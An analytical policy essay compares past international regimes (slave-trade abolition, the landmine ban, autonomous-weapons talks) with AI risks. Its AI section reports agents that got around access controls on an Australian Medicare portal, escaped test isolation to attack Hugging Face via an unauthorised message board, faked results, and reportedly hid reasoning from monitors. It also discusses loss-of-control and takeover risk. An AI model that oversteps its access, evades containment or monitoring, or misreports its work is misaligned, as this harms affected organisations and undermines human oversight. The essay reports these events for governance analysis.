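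Scrutiny has also shrunk because the UN is short of money, mainly because member states, above all the United States, have paid their contributions late or not at all. Volker Türk, the High Commissioner, said in December 2025 that his office had about $90 million less than it needed that year and had lost around 300 jobs. He also said that treaty committees had reviewed 103 states, down from 145 the year before, and that independent experts had made fewer country visits. When a committee lacks the money to meet, a government can avoid its questions without refusing to attend. If Creamer and Simmons are right that the benefits come from repeated reviews, holding fewer of them could also weaken scrutiny in countries that were cooperating.

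### When a government has reason to listen

Scrutiny is most likely to change a government's behavior where outsiders can see what it does. Anyone can check whether a government has passed a trafficking law or allowed an opposition party onto the ballot. Torture is harder to check because it is hidden and the government controls access, a problem that also faces anyone who wants to inspect AI developers. Visibility may explain part of the contrast Hafner-Burton found between political rights and terror.

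Scrutiny also depends on people inside the country who can use it. Davis, Murdie and Steinmetz (2012), in *Makers and Shapers*, argue that in repressive states, worsening abuse does not by itself reduce the number of citizens who believe their government respects human rights, because many do not know about the abuse until human rights organisations publicise it. Kenneth Roth, who led Human Rights Watch for almost three decades, wrote in a passage quoted by Canadian Lawyer that the "best" public to reach is the one where the abuse is taking place, and that foreign publics are useful if their countries provide aid or trade.

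Finally, the government has to value the critic's good opinion or something else the critic can withhold. This condition is the hardest for campaigners to create. In 2026 the United States had a free press and strong domestic critics, and organisations sent the UN nearly 200 submissions for the country's review, but the State Department answered that it gave the Council no credibility. Those organisations can still take the same evidence to American courts and voters, which the government has more reason to fear.

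## Whether advocacy can win a ban that is costly to states

A government gives up little when it responds to critics by passing a new law on trafficking. Campaigners have sometimes asked governments for much more, such as ending a profitable trade or giving up a weapon that armies wanted to keep.

### Britain and the Atlantic slave trade

Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried about half of the slaves taken across the Atlantic. Slaves in Britain's colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar. Parliament nevertheless banned the slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the slaves in the colonies. British governments also spent decades trying to make other countries stop trading slaves. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, Kaufmann and Pape call this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history.

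They call an action costly and moral only if the government justified it on moral grounds, it harmed the country's material interests on balance, and its strongest supporters bore part of the cost. By their count, about 5,000 British people died in the campaign against the slave trade, mainly of disease and mostly in the navy's West Africa Squadron. They estimate the economic cost as a yearly average from 1808 to 1867.

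| Source of loss | Share of national income |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs of suppression | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Slaving business given up, and goods no longer sold to slavers | 0.55% |
| Lower sales of British goods in West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lower sales to Britain's own West Indian colonies | 0.54% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
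| Dearer sugar for households in Britain | 0.24% |

These entries add up to 1.95 per cent, although Kaufmann and Pape give the total as 1.78. The difference equals the entry for West African exports, which may overlap with the supplies sold to slave traders. Either total is far above the 0.23 per cent of national income that rich countries gave in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

Chasing slave ships was the smallest part of the cost to Britain. Most of the cost was business that Britain lost by giving up slaves while its rivals went on buying them, so the estimate depends on how much of that business Britain would otherwise have kept. The historian Eric Williams argued that slavery in the sugar islands was already declining, in which case the loss would have been much smaller. Kaufmann and Pape reply that sugar production reached a record in 1805 and that Britain's share of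 it was still rising. In the 35 years after abolition, production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled.

France had a commercial reason to want its competitors to adopt equal pay, but Kaufmann and Pape are not convinced that Britain had a similar reason to stop other countries' slave trade after ending its own. By the late 1830s, when Britain began to press other countries hard, cutting off their supply of slaves would have raised the price of sugar for British consumers. The West Indian planters were almost the only people in Britain who stood to gain, and by then they had no political influence.

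### Why British voters accepted the cost

By the mid-eighteenth century, most people in Britain thought slavery was wrong because everyone has a right to liberty. Yet before the 1780s hardly anyone pressed the government to act. Kaufmann and Pape attribute the change to Protestant Dissenters, who belonged to churches outside the Church of England, and to evangelicals within it.

Many of these believers expected God to punish England as a nation for its part in slavery, and some saw the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as proof that the punishment had begun. Dissenters also had grievances, since the law barred them from the universities and various public offices. They saw the planters, the aristocracy and the Church as one corrupt system. Colonial governments persecuted their missionaries, and the Church owned two slave plantations in Barbados. Dissenters therefore saw the campaign against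 slavery as part of a wider effort to reform England.

Britain's religious Dissenters were never a majority, but after the electoral reform of 1832 they made up about 21 per cent of voters, and neither main party could safely lose their support. In 1833 campaigners sent Parliament more than 5,000 petitions against slavery, with nearly 1.5 million signatures. In 1841 a Whig government proposed to end the duties that protected sugar grown by free workers, and it fell after 33 of its own MPs deserted it. Kaufmann and Pape call this a "saintly logroll", in which politicians accept a costly moral programme because they need the support of the people who believe in it.

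On this account, shared moral concern seems weaker than Donnelly's explanation suggests. Many people in Britain sympathised with slaves abroad, but the most committed campaigners also believed that slavery endangered their own country. The Arctic haze case showed that states act on cross-border harm only if they believe in it. A fear of divine punishment could likewise lead a state to act, even though nobody could measure the harm.

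Foreign allies gave the British campaigners little help. American Quakers influenced them at the start, but the campaigners' links with French abolitionists made the cause look revolutionary after 1789 and set it back by more than a decade. Kaufmann and Pape warn that they cannot use this single case both to develop their theory and to test how widely it applies.

### Treaties, patrols and gunboats

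British abolitionists expected other countries to follow their example. Most slave-trading states agreed in principle to stop but refused to allow effective enforcement. International law protected merchant ships from search by foreign navies in peacetime, so a slave trader could escape a British patrol by flying another country's flag.

Britain therefore sought treaties that let each side's warships search the other's merchant ships, set up courts with judges from both countries, and allowed the seizure of ships fitted out to carry slaves even if none were aboard. Spain, which Britain had paid in 1817 to restrict its slave trade, accepted a model treaty in 1835. When Portugal held out, Parliament authorised the navy in 1839 to search Portuguese ships without one, and Portugal signed a satisfactory treaty three years later. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave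 ships, and within months Brazil began to enforce its ban.

Britain had much less success with strong states. France agreed to mutual searches in 1831, but seizures of French ships caused such anger that Britain had to suspend the agreement in 1845. France freed its colonial slaves after its own revolution in 1848. In 1841, the United States forced Britain to back down over its claimed right to check ships flying the American flag. The United States agreed to mutual searches only in 1862, during its civil war.

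Even with these treaties, traders shipped an average of 525,000 slaves a decade across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 per cent of the trade, and independent French and American decisions with ending the rest. Advocacy persuaded the British government, but the trade to Brazil and Cuba ended mainly because of British coercion.

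### The landmine treaty

The campaign against anti-personnel mines asked states to give up much less, and no navy enforced its demands. These mines explode when a person steps on them and can remain dangerous for decades after a war. Six non-governmental organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. They included groups of doctors, mine clearers and American veterans of the Vietnam War.

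Price examined the methods of the campaign to ban landmines in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998). Campaigners made mines a public issue by publicising how many civilians the weapons injured. They built a network that included sympathetic officials, and they grafted the ban onto the established rule that armies must distinguish between civilians and soldiers. They also demanded that governments explain why they needed mines, which shifted the burden of proof onto the weapon's defenders.

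Few people outside the armed forces had asked that question before. A 1996 International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) study of 26 conflicts found no evidence that anti-personnel mines had been decisive in any of them. Fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, signed an open letter supporting a ban. But a weapon can save soldiers' lives without deciding a war, and many serving officers still wanted to keep mines.

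Campaigners first tried to change the rules on mines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. Its 1996 review conference tightened the restrictions on mines but did not ban them. According to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, the process that led to the ban gained momentum after this single failure. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately, under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. When the United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea, the others refused, and it stayed out of the treaty.

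In December 1997, 122 states signed the Ottawa treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Its members have since destroyed more than 55 million mines, so they have acted on their commitment. But Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas have never joined. The treaty may have influenced some states outside it, since the United States largely gave up using these mines for many years. That restraint weakened when its disadvantages grew, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

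### Leaving when the danger returns

Five members that border Russia have left the treaty. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. They argued that the military threat had grown since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not provide for suspension. Under its terms, a withdrawal also cannot take effect while the departing state is at war.

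A government can leave the mine ban without changing its mind about mines. Suppose it values membership at 2 and expects mines to spare it a loss of 40 if another country invades. If the chance of invasion is 1 per cent, the expected loss from giving up mines is 0.4, so the government joins. If the chance rises to 10 per cent, the expected loss rises to 4, and it leaves. Finland and Poland became members only in 2012, when an invasion seemed unlikely.

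The threat from Russia does not fully explain why some states left the treaty, because Norway also borders Russia and chose to stay. Norway had hosted the final negotiations in 1997, and its government may value the treaty more than its neighbours do. Its land border with Russia is also much shorter than Finland's.

Russia had never accepted the ban, so its neighbours could not keep it compliant by threatening to use mines again. Members still benefited regardless of what Russia did, because their own mines would no longer injure their own civilians and they could take part in a cause that many of their citizens supported. These benefits were enough for most governments in peacetime.

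### A weapon defined by what it does

Autonomous weapons, which choose and attack their own targets once activated, are harder to define than mines. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what, when or where such a weapon will strike. The same drone may attack under a human pilot's control on one flight and choose its own target on another. Some autonomous weapons do not use artificial intelligence.

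The campaign to ban autonomous weapons, which Human Rights Watch and other groups launched in 2013, borrowed much from the landmine campaign. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) compared it with the campaigns against mines and blinding lasers, and argued that its strategy did not suit the problem. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them in war, but armies saw little need for them. Many armed forces expect autonomous weapons to be very useful, because these weapons can react faster than people and keep working when an enemy jams their radio link.

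*How (not) to stop the killer robots*, a summary by IFSH, the Hamburg research institute where Rosert works, gives their central objection that states cannot ban autonomous weapons as a category. They support a rule requiring meaningful human control over choosing and attacking a target, which would apply to how armies use a weapon, whatever it looks like.

The argument used against mines, that they cannot tell a child from a soldier, also works less well against autonomous weapons. Rosert and Sauer point out in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that if campaigners object to these weapons because they are indiscriminate, the weapons become acceptable once engineers improve them enough. They would put human dignity first, arguing that a machine should not decide to kill a person even if it identifies the person correctly. Better sensors would not remove that objection, but governments that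 do not share the moral view may find it easier to ignore.

Victims are also harder to use as evidence against autonomous weapons than against landmines. When a mine injures a farmer, the cause is clear. According to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), the UN attributes 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan this year to drones, but people still control these weapons remotely. Activists told the Associated Press that in a few conflict zones, armies have already deployed drones that can strike targets independently. But Anews notes that public information often does not establish how far a person was involved in a particular attack.

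### Large majorities in New York

Campaigners have won large votes in the UN General Assembly, though the early resolutions asked little of governments. In November 2023, the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 164 to 5, with eight abstentions, to ask the Secretary-General for a report on lethal autonomous weapons. United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* lists Russia and India among the opponents and China among those that abstained. The United States voted in favour, according to nd-aktuell's *Große Mehrheit gegen Kampfroboter*. The full Assembly adopted the resolution in December by 152 votes to 4.

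A year later, 166 states voted for a second resolution, with three against and fifteen abstentions. It arranged informal consultations but did not open treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) blames the lack of negotiations on a small number of states, notably the United States. In October 2026, 163 states in the disarmament committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. An instrument need not be legally binding, so some of the 163 may not have wanted a treaty.

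The most powerful states have different objections. Russia complained in 2023 that the resolution undermined the talks on autonomous weapons held in the CCW since 2014. India also preferred the CCW and thought a binding treaty premature. The United States took part in discussions but resisted binding rules, and its opposition has since widened. In December 2025 it voted with Russia against a resolution on military uses of AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5 (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*).

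China has seemed more willing to accept a ban, but on a very narrow definition. In a 2018 position paper, it described the weapons of concern as ones that nobody can stop once they have started and that learn beyond what their makers expect. Few generals would want such a weapon, so this ban would require China to give up almost nothing.

### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's 128 members met in Geneva in November 2026 for a review conference. Campaigners hoped it would open treaty negotiations, which Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel did not.

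Russia delayed the conference on the first day by objecting to the agenda. KPBS reports that the United States then proposed five years of discussion about non-binding guidelines. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed over the last two days. Delegates considered a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. By 2 a.m. on Saturday, they had a proposal to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and an hour and a half later neither was in the text.

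Members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a treaty was still possible. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity.

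Reports differ on how much blame the United States deserves. Løvold, who works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, says Russia and the United States both weakened the text. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays the Guardian's reporting, says diplomats accused Russia of acting in bad faith but thought the Americans were looking for a compromise. It also says that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey opposed a new binding law, while China and Iran supported a protocol or were open to one. Opposition therefore extended beyond Russia and the United States, and the consensus rule may have spared some governments from voting against a treaty.

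WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* notes that under this rule any single country can prevent an agreement. Løvold concludes that governments that want a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere, as the landmine campaigners did. A majority of governments could probably write one, but if the main military powers stayed out, its value would depend on what members gained without their participation.

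### What members gain when others stay out

| | Slave trade | Landmines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to powerful states | Nearly 2% of national income a year for Britain | Low for most, higher for those with a land border to defend | High in the view of states developing them |
| Visible victims | Many, though far from British voters | Many, with injuries clearly caused by mines | Many victims of drones, but seldom proof that a machine chose the target |
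| Definition and verification | Patrols could find captives or fittings on a ship | Inspectors can identify and count mines | Software can add or remove autonomy, often without visible change |
| Gain from joining when others do not | An end to the country's own part in the trade, at a material loss | Fewer injuries from its own mines | Some moral satisfaction, but no protection from other states' weapons |

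A ban is possible even when it requires large sacrifices, since Britain gave up far more to end the slave trade than any state has given up to ban mines. The British campaigners had the support of a large bloc of voters who wanted their country to leave the trade regardless of what other countries did. They also had the world's strongest navy on their side. But no comparable bloc of voters decides elections over autonomous weapons, and the states best able to pressure others are among those that want to keep the weapons.

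Each state is safer if its rivals give up autonomous weapons, so governments have a material reason to want a common rule, as they do with the chimneys in the ten-state illustration. The landmine treaty depended much less on states disarming in return for their rivals doing the same. But an inspector who examines a drone cannot tell what software it will run later. This makes cheating hard to detect and reciprocity hard to sustain, because a government that expects its rival to cheat has little reason to disarm first.

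A treaty among willing states could still stigmatize the weapons and discourage companies and allies from supplying them. It would be most fragile where the danger of war was greatest, as the landmine withdrawals suggest. A rule on human control, as Rosert and Sauer propose, would require states to give up less, because commanders also want weapons that behave predictably. Military powers could accept such a rule more easily, but outsiders would still struggle to check whether a person had really made the decision to attack.

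## Which AI risks cross borders and which stay at home

Autonomous weapons are one of many uses of AI that people want governments to limit, and some of the others do little harm outside the country that allows them. If a bank's software turns down women who could repay a loan, hardly anyone abroad is worse off. If an AI system breaks into computers through the internet, those computers could be in any country. The earlier cases suggest six questions for judging which of these risks could lead to an international regime:

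- **Does the harm cross borders?** No government could protect its people from ozone loss on its own.
- **Do governments agree that the harm is serious?** Arctic haze crossed borders, but nobody had shown that it did much damage, and no treaty followed.
- **Can governments exchange restraint for restraint?** They can limit factory smoke in this way, but not unequal inheritance laws.
- **Are the victims visible?** Campaigners against landmines could show who had been injured and by what.
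- **Would a government gain by binding its successors?** Several new democracies wanted a European court for this reason.
- **What would powerful states give up?** The United States stayed out of the landmine treaty when other governments refused to exempt its mines in Korea.

The table applies these questions to seven risks. The entries are rough judgements.

| Risk | Crosses borders | Agreement on the harm | Restraint for restraint | Visible victims | Gain from binding successors | Cost to powerful states | Closest earlier case |
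|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Yes | On its reach, not its likelihood | Yes, if states can check | Few so far | Small | High | Ozone |
| Cyber or biological attack | Yes | Stronger for cyber | In part | Yes for cyber | Small | Low for crime, high for state hacking | Piracy and drug bans |
| Pressure to cut safety | Yes | On its direction, not its size | Yes, if states can check | Few | Small | High for the leader | Equal pay in Europe |
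| State surveillance | Mostly no | Divided by political values | No | Often hidden | Large for insecure democracies | High | European Convention |
| Discriminatory decisions | Mostly no | Fairly strong | No | Often unaware | Moderate | Low | CEDAW |
| Job loss | In part, through trade | Weak | In part | Yes, but the cause is unclear | Small | High | 1906 night-work agreement |
| Concentration of power | At home and abroad | Weak | Only between near equals | Few | Large at home | Very high | Failed rules on monopolies |

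The number of people a risk affects is a poor guide to whether it crosses borders. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic once it affects about a tenth of the world's population, and gives mass unemployment as a possible example. Automation could put that many people out of work while each government remained able to help its own unemployed.

### Agents that escaped their tests

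In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, got into an Australian government website. An AI agent is a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*, the agent was researching Australian health spending when it ran into access controls on a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It worked around them, opened non-public files and wrote files onto an internal server. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information.

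The known damage was small, but it crossed a border without anyone intending it. OpenAI said that the intrusion happened during an internal evaluation. The company discovered it in August and told Australia on 10 September, a delay Albanese called "way too long". Australia was like Keohane's downstream country, which does not know what the polluter discharges. Requiring companies to report such intrusions within days would burden them little and could help every government, even if governments agreed on nothing else.

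A more serious incident followed in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing its models' hacking skills, with some safeguards reduced, when the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models.

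METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which OpenAI agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. About 1,200 agents used the board and roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

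Hugging Face is also an American company, so this incident is better evidence that a developer can lose control of its agents than that the harm crosses borders. The Medicare case does show that an agent can reach a foreign government's computers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. An agent that fakes a result may harm nobody outside the company, so probably only some of the 44 affected other countries.

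### What experts agree on

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt to establish what experts agree on, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to do so, and an opportunity, such as access to power grids or cloud computing.

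Some experts think such a loss of control could end in human extinction. Others think AI systems will never become capable enough, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems at the time could not cause a loss of control this severe. But they used evidence published before December 2025, so they could not consider the incidents of the following summer.

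Several later warnings are more urgent. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15 per cent. In November he said an AI takeover would be about as likely as not if AI companies built as fast as they could and nobody intervened. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026), which reports both statements, calls such projections subjective. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned in September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, according to Associated Press' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

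Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, objects that people often discuss human extinction without quantifiable evidence. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, which relays reporting by WIRED, says she is more concerned that unreliable AI models could cause catastrophic failures in nuclear systems. Radiation from a nuclear accident can cross borders, so AI could still pose an international risk even if her doubts about extinction are right.

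Nobody has settled how large the risk of losing control of AI is. *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that former insiders warned the New York City Council about this risk in October, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how big it was. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. People can agree on caution while holding very different views of the danger. They can also agree on what to study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes ways of assessing loss-of-control risk.

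Part of the disagreement is about definitions. In September, a UN scientific panel described loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says significant loss-of-control events are already happening, and gives the Hugging Face incident as an example. His claim is reasonable under the panel's definition, but the incident does not meet the stricter one that Bengio and colleagues use, because OpenAI regained control.

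Loss of control over AI most resembles ozone depletion in how far the harm would reach. In 1987 researchers were more certain that CFCs would harm people in every country than they were about how much ozone had already been lost. A powerful AI system that nobody could stop would threaten people well beyond the country that built it, and experts disagree mainly about whether such a system will exist. With forests, it was unclear whether the harm crossed borders. Loss of control is therefore a stronger candidate for a treaty than forests were, but a weaker one than ozone was.

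The dispute about AI will also be harder to settle than the one about ozone. Scientists could measure ozone loss before most of the damage had happened, but nobody can measure an AI takeover in advance, and small incidents do not show how likely a much larger one is. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas AI developers have no obvious substitute for their most advanced systems.

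In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026) notes that governments acted quickly on ozone but have struggled to act on climate change, despite a fairly clear scientific consensus. He argues that AI moves faster than climate change, and that there is neither a consensus on it nor much willingness to coordinate. He thinks major change in international institutions requires a crisis, as the founding of the United Nations did. If he is right, the worst AI risks pose a special problem because, as Grey and Segerie point out, humanity could not learn from an existential catastrophe and improve its safeguards afterward. The crisis would therefore have to frighten governments into negotiating without doing irreversible harm.

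### Whether rivals have a common interest

In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, Bayer (2025) proposes starting with the risk of losing control of AI, because it threatens every government. She compares it to an alien invasion, against which rivals might set aside their disputes. Her proposed treaty would not mention human rights, and it would leave jobs and civil liberties to each country, since governments disagree about the values involved. She adds that the danger seems distant, so governments would expect to give up little by compromising. But a government that thinks the danger is distant also sees less to gain from preventing it.

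Mediafax reports that Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, supports a slowdown but describes the race between the United States and China as a fight for dominance. In the report, Bengio and colleagues explain how competition discourages caution. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor, and a government may hesitate to impose safety rules its rivals lack, especially if it expects early adoption to bring a lasting advantage.

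This competitive pressure creates an externality. A company that skips a safety test benefits from releasing earlier, but if its agents escape, people elsewhere suffer part of the harm. Skipping the test also puts cautious competitors at a greater disadvantage.

An invented example shows when rivals would want to limit this pressure. Two equally advanced countries are trying to build a very powerful AI system, which is worth 10 to whichever finishes first. A catastrophe would cost each of them 100. The chance of a catastrophe is 2 per cent if both are careful, 6 per cent if one rushes and 10 per cent if both rush. Each country has an even chance of finishing first unless only one rushes, in which case that country always wins.

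| What the two countries do | Result for a careful country | Result for a country that rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 5 − 2 = 3 | – |
| One rushes | 0 − 6 = −6 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Both rush | – | 5 − 10 = −5 |

Each country does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and each ends up with −5. They would each get 3 if they could agree to be careful and trust each other to comply. This is the common interest Bayer has in mind.

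A country that is ahead has more to lose from an agreement. Suppose the leader would win a race nine times out of ten but fears that a joint limit would let its rival catch up, leaving it with only an even chance. The limit would reduce its expected winnings from 9 to 5, so it would gain from the agreement only if the limit lowered the chance of a catastrophe by more than 4 percentage points. In the example the chance falls by 8 points, from 10 to 2 per cent, so the leader should agree. If its officials believed the limit would lower the chance by only 1 point, they would refuse. The country behind would want the agreement in either case, because it would also gain a better chance of winning.

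The disagreement over a common interest is therefore partly about the size of the danger. An official who shared Christiano's estimates could easily believe that a strict limit was worth 4 points, while one persuaded by Khlaaf would want to see evidence first. Bayer argues that if nations cannot trust each other even on this threat, some of them must be planning to use autonomous AI against their adversaries. Less sinister possible explanations are that the leader thinks the danger is small or that each side expects the other to cheat.

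Cheating would be hard to detect. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports claims by unnamed sources that some advanced internal models have shown signs of concealing their reasoning from the people who monitor them. If developers cannot reliably monitor their own models, foreign inspectors would probably find it even harder.

Bayer suggests an international register of the software interfaces that connect the most capable models to other programs, with the power to suspend access. The register would probably not have stopped the models in the Hugging Face incident. That incident mainly involved an internal research model that OpenAI had not released, and the models got online by exploiting weaknesses in the company's systems.

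Governments might find it easier to track the specialised chips that advanced AI requires. Chesterman cites American export controls as proof that a state can restrict other countries' access to computing power. Bayer accepts that chip controls could have some effect, but warns that strict limits may encourage illegal trade and secret development.

The equal pay rule in the Treaty of Rome is the closest precedent for a rule driven by competitive pressure. France wanted the rule because it feared that countries paying women less would undercut its industries, and a government that requires careful AI safety testing could want a common rule for the same reason. But the European Community had a court and a common market that its members valued. No member could expect to dominate the others permanently by paying women less, while some governments may hope that AI will give them a lasting advantage.

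### Attacks carried out with AI

Misuse of AI is most like piracy and drug trafficking, whose bans Nadelmann studied. A criminal can use AI to attack a hospital in another country, and a disease made with AI's help in one laboratory could spread to every country. No country's police can deal with either threat alone.

The evidence is stronger for cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues found that criminal groups and state-linked attackers were already using AI, though it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist interviewed by WIRED, thinks attackers could have an advantage for the next few years because defenders need time to adapt.

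Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Steph Guerra, a biologist at the research organisation RAND, warns that AI tools for planning experiments could reduce the time and expertise an attacker needs. Bengio and colleagues found it hard to judge how far practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, would still stop an attacker.

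Powerful states would give up little by preventing terrorists from making diseases, but much more by ending their own cyberattacks. Anthropic reported in 2025 that hackers had used its AI against about 30 companies and government agencies around the world. According to the Associated Press, the company thought a Chinese state-sponsored group was very likely responsible. In Nadelmann's account, states were often the main practitioners of activities they later banned. Cyberattacks may still be at the stage where states practice them rather than ban them, which makes a general ban less likely than cooperation against criminals.

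Any ban would also be harder to enforce than the ban on piracy. Some developers release open-weight models, which other people can download and run on their own computers. These copies are harder to find than pirate ships because, like heroin, they are easy to hide. The developer cannot recall them, and users can remove their safeguards more easily than those of closed models.

### Biased software and state surveillance

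Chesterman argues that governments can deal with bias and unsafe products by applying existing human rights norms and product liability laws. On this view, discriminatory software needs better enforcement at home. He thinks the main gap in global rules is the lack of "red lines" against AI that humans could not control or contain.

CEDAW, the closest precedent for discriminatory decisions, supports his argument. Its broad definition of discrimination covers a bank that rejects women, whether a computer or a manager makes the decision.

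People harmed by AI may still find existing law hard to use. Grey and Segerie point to a database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, and their examples include biased hiring and lending. But a woman rejected by biased software may see only the rejection, whereas a daughter can read in the law that she will inherit half as much as her brother. Bengio and colleagues add that victims may be unable to trace a harm to a particular design choice. Responsibility may also be divided among the company that developed the model, the one that built a product with it and the one that used the product. Governments could reduce these problems without a treaty, for example by requiring banks to test their software and publish the results.

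The match with CEDAW is weaker where software crosses borders. A small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, underlie products in many countries, so a flaw in one model could affect loan applicants in all of them. But a government can forbid its banks to use a foreign product, unlike ultraviolet light, which it cannot keep out. An international rule would also have drawbacks, and Bengio and colleagues mention lost sovereignty, slow negotiations and less freedom for countries to try different approaches.

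State surveillance also does most of its harm at home, although some governments watch exiles abroad. The European Convention is the closest parallel, because a new democracy may fear what later governments would do with AI that can track large numbers of people. In the earlier example of self-binding, the treaty's benefit was 6 and the loss of sovereignty was 4.

AI could raise or lower that benefit. If AI surveillance made a dictatorship twice as harmful, the benefit would double to 12. But if a dictator could also use the surveillance to find and arrest anyone who helped to bring a case, the treaty might prevent only a twentieth of the loss instead of a fifth. The benefit would then fall to 3, less than the cost. A government that wants to bind its successors would do better to limit surveillance tools before it builds them.

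The convention's court also relies on people to bring cases, and someone who does not know the government is watching her is unlikely to bring one. Established democracies may resist limits too. Chesterman describes a 2026 dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, after Amodei asked the department not to use the company's model for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. A supplier's conditions can restrain a government for a while, but the government can look for another supplier.

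### Jobs and concentrated power

Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that around 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 per cent in emerging ones are highly exposed to AI, meaning AI could do or help with some of their tasks. Some economists expect new jobs to make up for those lost, while others think wages and employment would fall sharply if AI became better than people at nearly everything. Studies in the United States and Denmark found no link between AI and overall employment, but several others found fewer early-career workers in the most exposed occupations.

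People who lose their jobs are easy to find, but it is often hard to show that AI was the cause. Some of them will live in a different country from the employer that automated their work. If an American company replaces a call centre in the Philippines with AI, for example, the company saves money and the workers there lose their income.

The 1906 European agreement on night work is a partial match, since it also dealt with competition between countries. But those governments wanted to end the practice, whereas most governments want the productivity gains that AI could bring. Bengio and colleagues point out that job losses and productivity gains often come from the same uses of AI. A treaty that prevented the job losses could therefore also prevent much of the productivity gain, while a government that helps its own unemployed can keep that gain.

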